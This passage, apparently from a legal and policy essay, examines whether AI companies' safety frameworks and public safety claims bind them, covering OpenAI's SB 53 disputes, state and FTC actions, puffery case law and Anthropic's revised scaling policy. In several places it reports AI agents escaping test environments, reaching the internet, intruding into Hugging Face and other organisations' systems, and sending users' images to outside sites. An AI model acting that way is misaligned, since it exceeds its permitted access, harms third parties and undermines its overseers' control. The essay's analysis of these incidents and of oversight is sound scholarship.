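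Other results in the card conflict. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. These results don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had never set a score or a number of hours at which it begins.

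The definitions of High cyber capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can be rated High on cyber if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that can do so without supervision already has something very close to long-range autonomy. It can also be rated High if it can automate finding and exploiting software flaws, which takes less independence, so the two conditions aren't identical. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out either.

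OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High cyber threshold, but rated it High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, it did the opposite and relied on the lack of evidence that the model had this ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the model would have been in the top row of the truth table, where everyone agrees that the safeguards are necessary.

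The two readings therefore differ mostly over what OpenAI must do when it is unclear whether the model is autonomous. Under OpenAI's reading, the company needs no safeguards until there is reason to think the model is autonomous. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model isn't autonomous, or protect against misalignment in some other way, before using it widely inside the company.

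OpenAI probably hadn't shown enough to meet the second standard. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But it checked the model's actions only afterwards, and conceded that this didn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". On the Midas Project's reading, that concession comes close to admitting a breach. But OpenAI itself disclosed this fact, the most damaging in the case, on the day of the release, which counts against any suggestion that it hid the problem.

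OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding "and long-range autonomy" to the safeguard entry. SB 53 would have allowed the change if OpenAI published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI promised to clarify the point in future versions. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

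The clause had already come up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The escape shows that the danger described in the framework's risk column was real, though not that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February.

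### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU. It identifies itself as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk and describes capability levels, from Tier 1 to Tier 3, that OpenAI can use to rate a model.

The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's reports on three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI had assigned none in these reports. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

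OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It didn't claim that the reports included the tiers. The finding that the tiers were missing applies to the three reports the Midas Project examined, and anyone can repeat the search on OpenAI's later reports.

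The reply makes the Frontier Governance Framework sound like a description of what OpenAI does elsewhere. But once a company has named a document as its framework under SB 53, it has to comply with that document. What remains is whether the document, together with the Act, required OpenAI to publish a tier. The argument that it did has three steps:

1. Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model's risks have reached a new tier, and it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether to accept what remains.
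2. It documents the results in a report on the model, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires.
3. SB 53 requires that report to include summaries of the company's risk assessments and their results, by the time of deployment.

If OpenAI settled on a tier, it should probably have published it. But it may not have had to settle on one, because it promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The Act also calls for summaries, which can convey a result without using the word "tier". How much this helps OpenAI depends on the kind of risk.

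| Kind of risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework | What readers lose without a tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High and Critical, which Tiers 2 and 3 repeat almost word for word | Very little |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High and Critical for biology and chemistry, again nearly identical | Little |
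| Harmful manipulation | None, since the approach is "exploratory" | None | Nothing, as there was no tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only AI self-improvement, which overlaps in part | Most of the assessment |

The complaint is close to a technicality for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and readers can see that this amounts to Tier 3 by comparing the two frameworks. The complaint fails for manipulation because Forlini's description of three tiers in every category doesn't match the document.

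The serious omission is loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so a reader can't work out the missing tier from another rating. OpenAI could argue that it wasn't yet practicable to use tiers it called exploratory. But according to a plainer sentence in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from three of the four risks, including loss of control. Either OpenAI made those estimates and SB 53 required a summary of them, with or without tiers, or it didn't make them and wasn't following its framework.

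OpenAI's best reply would be that it reported the substance under other headings. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, for example, described outside tests for deception and sabotage, which are relevant to loss of control. If the three later reports contain similar tests, a court would have to decide whether they count as a summary of an assessment under the framework. OpenAI didn't make this argument to Forlini.

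Reaching a tier doesn't trigger any particular safeguard, so the tiers matter less than they might seem to. The document promises only "appropriate" measures suited to the model's capability, although Forlini wrote that OpenAI had committed to different measures for each tier. The harm from a missing tier is that the public doesn't learn what OpenAI concluded.

### Which framework binds OpenAI?

OpenAI now has two frameworks, and they differ in what they cover and how firmly.

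The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework follows SB 53 and sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the Preparedness Framework contains the firmer duties, including the disputed safeguard entry. The newer Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule about misalignment safeguards for internal use, and it applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", which it doesn't list.

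In February, the Midas Project assumed that SB 53 bound OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's reply to Nolan didn't contest this. Since May, OpenAI has been able to answer the same accusation by saying that the safeguard entry is voluntary. A critic would have a decent response, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices. But when a company has publicly named one document as its legal framework, a court may well consider only that document.

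Anthropic had made a similar division before the law took effect, designating a new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner and complains that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The arrangement can be defended on the grounds that a company would probably publish fewer ambitions if each became a legal duty, and that it can update a voluntary policy faster when new risks appear. But readers can no longer assume that a firm promise in a company's best-known safety policy is legally binding.

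SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so voluntary promises can have legal consequences too. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, knowing it hadn't, it could break that rule even if a different framework were the binding one.

### What an investigation could settle

An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could do more in these cases than in most of the earlier disputes, but what they could do would differ from case to case.

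In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, drafts and emails from early 2025 could confirm or refute OpenAI's claim about its "intended meaning". If they showed that the authors wanted the safeguards for every High cyber model, OpenAI's explanation would itself start to look like a misleading statement. If they showed that the authors always had autonomy in mind, the explanation would be honest, and the exemption for good faith would probably protect it. But a judge would still have to decide whether a published promise means what its authors privately intended or what the public could reasonably take from it, and no record can settle that question.

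The missing tiers require less interpretation. Anyone can check whether a report contains a tier, and the records would show whether OpenAI had worked one out. If OpenAI recorded a tier but left it out, that would suggest the report was incomplete. If there was no tier and no estimate of the risk of losing control, the obvious accusation would be that OpenAI had ignored its own framework, and it would have to explain why the work wasn't appropriate or practicable. Those words are vague, but a company could hardly rely on them if it had never considered the question.

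The accusation about loss of control therefore looks easier to prove, and it might establish that OpenAI left something out of a document. The accusation about misalignment safeguards looks more important because it concerns whether OpenAI used a potentially dangerous model throughout the company without the protection it had promised.

The penalties for both are small. OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for the missing tiers if each release counted as one violation, though the Act doesn't specify how to count violations. Gallagher notes that investors valued the company at $730 billion, and $1 million is the same share of that as 14 cents is of $100,000. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

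Gallagher wants outside experts to write the standards and independent auditors to check compliance. She also gives the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thinks SB 53 is stronger for leaving the technical content to companies while the technology is changing so fast. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company leave its own triggers unclear, since the legislature could require each framework to state when a duty begins and let the company choose that point.

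### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office acted more openly after the summer's security incidents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a formal investigation, announced in August, into the "Hugging Face incident", named after a company that hosts AI models. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and his department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that Bonta told an interviewer his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

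California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's case summary, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions deceptive claims about safety. Neither summary mentions the disputed safeguard entry or the missing tiers. The suit and the first complaint both concern protection against models that OpenAI was using internally, but an allegation about inadequate safeguards can succeed or fail without anyone deciding what "in conjunction with" meant.

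Bonta's public silence on the Midas Project's two complaints is weak evidence about whether they are right. His office announced its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but in February it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, so it may be pursuing either complaint without saying so. It may also have put them aside because the penalties are small, or because a case about a real security breach is easier to explain to a court than one about a table. Or it may have investigated and concluded that OpenAI complied. His silence would be stronger evidence if SB 53 required the Attorney General to answer complaints within a fixed time or publish his reasons for closing them, but it does not.

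From January 2027, the Act requires the Attorney General to publish annual reports on what employees have told him about possible violations. These reports will combine and anonymise the information, so they may show that someone reported a frontier developer without identifying the developer.

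## How do courts and regulators treat broad safety promises?

SB 53 applies only to the largest developers, and only California's Attorney General can enforce its penalties. Other American law applies to any company's safety promises, and courts applied it to corporate principles long before anyone published principles for AI. A critic can challenge a broken principle as a breach of contract, which requires a promise definite enough to enforce, or as deception, which requires a factual claim likely to mislead.

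### When a published promise is a contract

Judges often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by legal scholars. Under it, a contract's terms are definite enough if they provide "a basis for determining the existence of a breach" and for choosing a remedy. This test is nearly the same as asking whether a clause is checkable.

Contract law is more lenient than the six questions in one respect, because judges fill some gaps. If a contract has no deadline, a court will usually require performance within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments were not a contract, so Google's critics could not ask a judge to decide whether three weeks after release was a reasonable time to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

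The Seoul commitments and most other AI principles are not contracts, because a contract requires an exchange. The companies made promises to the world in general and got nothing specific in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it, but in California the promise must be clear and unambiguous. An employee who joined Anthropic because its leaders had said it would not "meaningfully" advance the frontier would struggle to show that the promise was clear enough.

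Even a fairly precise published policy can fail as a contract. Northwest Airlines told customers on its website that it would share their details only with businesses involved in their trip. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave NASA passenger records for research on airline security. Passengers sued, and in 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their claims. He treated the privacy policy as a general statement of policy and noted that no passenger claimed to have read it. Other courts have since enforced privacy policies that customers accepted as part of their terms of service. An AI company that wanted customers to be able to enforce its safety framework could therefore write it into their contracts.

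### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its promise to develop AI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The case is the best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's ideals in court, and it ended in May 2026 without a ruling on what those ideals required.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement". OpenAI said no such agreement existed. The supposed terms came largely from emails and OpenAI's founding documents, and Musk withdrew the case that June before a judge could rule on them. He sued again in federal court in August. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She considered it a close question whether the founders' writings had created an enforceable promise.

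By the end of the trial, Musk's main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the second alleging that OpenAI had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI disputed both. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but the judge accepted it. She found "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion (Michigan Public, 2026) and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026).

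OpenAI therefore won the case, but no court found that it had kept its founding promises or that they were too vague to enforce. Musk also did not establish that those promises were binding.

The time limit for suing causes trouble for anyone who relies on a promise as open as OpenAI's. Musk had three years. When a company misses a fixed deadline, it is clear when the three years begin. But if it moves away from its mission over several years, a donor who sues early may have too little evidence, and one who waits for more may be too late.

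### Codes of ethics as puffery

Puffery is a claim too general for anyone to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". It can't be the basis of a fraud case, even if the coffee is bad. Courts have often treated corporate codes of ethics as puffery.

In Hewlett-Packard's code of conduct, chief executive Mark Hurd invited readers to "build trust in everything we do by living our values". Hurd resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated the code. The share price fell and investors sued, arguing that HP had misled them by promoting its ethical standards. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for HP, holding that the code was aspirational and that publishing it did not imply that everyone at the company would always follow it.

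So the investors lost even though HP itself had found a violation. In a case like this, investors must show both that the company broke its principles and that they could reasonably have relied on those principles.

The insurer Cigna won a similar case in 2019. Its code said that employees had "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do" and stressed the importance of complying with the law. The US government later barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans for serious compliance failures. The appeals court in New York called Cigna's statements a textbook example of puffery.

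The same court had reached a different result in 2014, in a case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. In the prospectus for its American share offering, JinkoSolar described its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the case proceed because the description could have led investors to think the precautions were working reasonably well, even though JinkoSolar hadn't promised perfect compliance.

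An AI company that declares a "deep commitment to safety" is in much the same position as Cigna, whose statements about regulatory compliance the Second Circuit found too generic for investors to rely on. A company that tells customers its staff watch every agent around the clock is closer to JinkoSolar, whose prospectus described pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. The same court let investors' claims against JinkoSolar proceed because that description could mislead them if the company left out serious pollution problems it already had.

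The puffery rule has a sensible purpose. If every breach of a code of ethics were fraud, companies would have good reason not to publish their ideals, and employees could no longer cite those ideals to their managers. But the rule also lets companies benefit from sounding principled without having to prove much.

### Promises, facts and misleading impressions

Courts treat a broken promise differently from a false statement of fact. In an ordinary fraud case, someone who breaks a promise has lied only if they never intended to keep it. Regulators can act against a wider range of broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has for years brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It also acted against Snapchat in 2014 for claiming that messages would "disappear forever" when recipients could save them in several ways.

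Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, sets out how the FTC's rules would apply to AI safety claims. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

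Brinsa, a consultant, argues that words like "sandboxed" and "monitored" may be harmless in one setting but a testable claim in another, such as a sales presentation telling a business that the seller's agents run in contained environments. The table shows how courts and regulators would probably treat four statements, of which only the first is real.

| Statement | As a term of a contract | As a claim to the public |
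|---|---|---|
| "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (OpenAI's Charter) | Too indefinite, with no particular person on the other side | Probably puffery |
| "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | Too indefinite unless the contract defines "safe" | Depends on what a reasonable parent would take it to mean |
| "We will publish a test report before each release" | Definite, if a customer's contract includes it | A promise, so a private fraud case would need proof that the company never meant to keep it |
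| "Our test machines have no internet access" | Definite | A factual claim, which one connected machine would make false |

The distinction between promises and facts also affects Google's 2025 principles. Google removed the word "will", which made the text read more like factual claims. Most of these claims are probably too general for the change to matter, but a specific one could in theory be easier to challenge as false than the old promises were.

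It may also be hard to show that a misleading sentence in a system card affected anyone's decision, because few consumers read system cards when choosing a chatbot. The same sentence would be easier to challenge in an advertisement or on a page for parents.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. The demands ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was looking for potential consumer-protection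 violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The FTC hasn't publicly identified any statement that it considers false. But its request for marketing materials alongside incident records suggests that one line of inquiry is to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A similar demand to OpenAI in 2023 covered all the company's public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy, and any research into how consumers understood them, according to the law firm FKKS.

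The agency could also argue that a practice was unfair, which doesn't require a misleading statement. It would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Brinsa notes that speculative harm doesn't count, so general fear of advanced AI would not be enough. A better candidate for an unfairness claim is OpenAI's disclosure in September that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

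On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received such demands too. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

### Eight states and the word "safe"

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Arizona Attorney General's Office said its case was about "Deceiving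 Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT". Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot encourages people to hurt themselves and others.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and special protections for younger users. "Industry-leading" is fairly close to puffery, but a court can check whether the listed protections exist.

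A lot may depend on whether "safe" is a factual claim. OpenAI can reasonably argue that nobody takes the word to mean free of all risk, just as nobody expects that of a safe car. The states can answer that a parent would take it to mean, at least, that the product won't coach a child to commit suicide. The states have the better argument if OpenAI used the word when addressing parents or other users about such dangers. If the word appeared only in a mission statement, the Cigna case would be a closer match.

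Uber's experience suggests that companies can't assume "safe" is too vague a word to be sued over. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber in 2014 over slogans such as "safest ride on the road" and its praise for its background checks, which didn't include fingerprints. In 2016 Uber agreed to stop using the slogan and to pay $10 million, with another $15 million due if it broke the terms. Because Uber settled, no court ruled on the slogan, but the prosecutors' case was stronger because they could compare the general claim with a specific practice.

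Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, also starts from a specific policy. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental-control policy. The Florida Attorney General's Office claims "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Plaintiffs often draft complaints this way because they can't see a company's internal records until a case is under way. With a published statement, they can show what the company said before they have the records to compare it with.

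After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the states had an even more specific description to test. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not checked whether its test environment was "secure and isolated", and that it was not. An agent's escape is enough to show that an environment wasn't isolated, without any theory of AI safety. To bring a deception case, though, the states would have to show that OpenAI had described the environment this way before the escape, to people who might have acted on it.

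The penalties could be much larger than under SB 53. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the total would be $1 billion. Courts may count violations differently, but OpenAI has reason to take the threat seriously. Shortly before the suits against OpenAI, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

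### A complaint that takes the companies at their word

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits rely on the companies' own statements that the technology is dangerous, whereas the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of claiming that a dangerous product was safe.

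Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins by describing the attack on Hugging Face, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote executives' warnings about AI and write that "Defendants are not wrong". Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

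The plaintiffs' opening paragraphs don't cite any charter, pledge or safety framework that the companies broke. The plaintiffs therefore avoid most of the difficulties other critics have faced. They don't have to show what "strict" or "commensurate" means, or which version of a policy was in force. They also don't have to prove that the companies lied, because their argument is strongest if the companies were telling the truth.

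They do need a law that the conduct violates. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs usually show that a practice is unlawful by pointing to some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five unlawful practices:

- recursive self-improvement;
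- building AGI or superintelligence;
- putting advanced systems into use despite catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that their developers may be unable to contain.

Hacking looks like the easiest of these to connect to an existing law, because computer-crime statutes already forbid unauthorised access. But those statutes generally require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, and the companies can reply that no employee told the agents to break in. The plaintiffs also argue that the conduct as a whole is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. A judge who accepted that would still have to decide whether to order a halt to all new models, which is a very broad remedy for one court to impose.

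Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission. The four groups may therefore be able to sue, though the companies will probably contest their right to do so.

The companies had filed no response by 13 November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs, who write that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This answers an argument the companies might make, that somebody will build the technology anyway.

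### What a cautious lawyer would advise

The Cigna and JinkoSolar cases suggest that, unfortunately, a company drafting AI principles would be safer writing that it is "committed to the responsible testing of agents" than that its test machines are cut off from the internet. The commitment is almost impossible to prove false, while one wrong setting could make the claim about the machines false without anyone at the company knowing.

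Brinsa recounts a similar case at Anthropic. The company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Three Claude models used the connection to enter the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incidents. An instruction to a model isn't advertising, so it deceived no customers. But if Anthropic had put the same statement in a sales brochure, it would have been making a false claim in good faith, and regulators would have asked what basis it had for the claim.

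Being candid about risk can also hurt a company. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's prospectus on how much harm AI could cause, and a lawyer might advise executives to give fewer probabilities of disaster in interviews. But a company selling shares can get into worse trouble for hiding a serious risk than for admitting it.

Joint promises can also expose developers to antitrust claims. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition. Asilomar principle 5 calls for developers to cooperate on safety. If they do so by agreeing on an exact timetable for slowing down, their promise becomes easier to check, but it may also give these plaintiffs clearer evidence of an agreement.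 A vague statement of shared concern would be safer in court but much less useful.

Companies still make specific claims, and they have commercial reasons to. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier will want to know who can see its data and what the AI agents can access. A supplier that says only "We take safety seriously" doesn't answer those questions, and a competitor may give a more specific answer. JinkoSolar presumably described its round-the-clock teams to reassure investors.

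Liability can make a true claim more valuable. A careless company can easily copy a vague ideal, so the ideal doesn't help customers tell careful companies from careless ones. A specific claim is riskier for a careless company to copy because it could lead to a lawsuit. The rule requiring a reasonable basis adds to this, because a company has to check that its test machines are isolated before advertising that they are.

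This argument is strongest for claims that customers care about and can check, such as how a company stores their data. It is weaker for a promise to pause development if risks reach a certain level. The public would benefit from the pause, but an individual customer might prefer a supplier that keeps releasing better models. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to be precise about the promises that matter most to the public, and the law gives them some reason to stay vague.

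## What happens to precise promises when they start to bind?

Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, although the law gives companies little reason to make such promises. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and critics accused it of breaking its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy containing the promise, so the accusation holds only if withdrawing a promise counts as breaking it.

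### The old clauses and the new ones

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a stated capability. ASL-3, for example, was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons. The table compares version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, with version 3.0, adopted on 24 February 2026.

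| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | To carry out a company plan, and to argue for stricter industry-wide measures that Anthropic won't promise to follow alone |
| If safeguards fall short | Use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of any model at least as capable until security is adequate | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
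| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from a model with bad goals are acceptable | No duty at this level, only at the higher threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Exit | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones and so poses a serious risk to the world | None, because the promises to delay already depend on rivals |
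| Changing the policy | Publish the new text "before any changes take effect" | Publish it "prior to or on its effective date" |

The detailed steps for pausing in version 2.2 applied to ASL-3, and Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). After that, only the general promise in the first row and the ASL-4 level, which Anthropic had left largely undefined, might have stopped its training. Anthropic therefore withdrew the mostly undefined part of the policy and kept the detailed part.

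### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such trials finish.

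Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its evidence was too uncertain, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

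That last point explains why Anthropic couldn't promise the safeguards, but not why it dropped the pause. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards were out of reach, and a company can always stop. The decision therefore rests on Anthropic's argument that pausing while rivals carried on would make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

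Williams and Freund, who compared the two versions for the research institute GovAI, report a further reason. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exit, or drop it and explain why. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

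Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such definitions would have been the worst outcome for outsiders, because the promise to pause would have stayed on the website and Anthropic could have truthfully reported keeping it.

### Breaking a promise and taking it back

Suppose a friend promises on Monday to help you move house on Saturday, then tells you on Thursday that he has changed his mind. That is better than not turning up, but he has still broken his promise, because only you could release him from it. If he had said on Monday that he planned to come but his plans might change, you could be disappointed but couldn't accuse him of much.

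Anthropic's written policy was closer to the second case. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Going by the policy's text, then, Anthropic withdrew the promise. To show a violation, a critic would need to find a model that Anthropic trained or released before 24 February 2026 without the safeguards required by the version then in force.

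Some of Anthropic's employees had described the policy as much firmer, however. Mowshowitz collects several examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the 2023 version, Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of new models, delaying their release, or both, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses.

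Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair literal reading of his comments. But people who ask when a company will pause want to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a list of conditions the company can delete.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, though he thanks it for admitting this in advance. He adds that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to keep the promise merely because it had made it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but believed a company should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, described the rewrite as trying to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm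 "if you are just playing around with different commitments".

The critics have a better case here than in the dispute over whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier, because Hubinger made his comments in public. If Habryka's recollections are also accurate, employees gave assurances that the company didn't honour. But those assurances were about how Anthropic would treat the policy in future, and the policy itself didn't include them.

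### How an exit changes what counts as a breach

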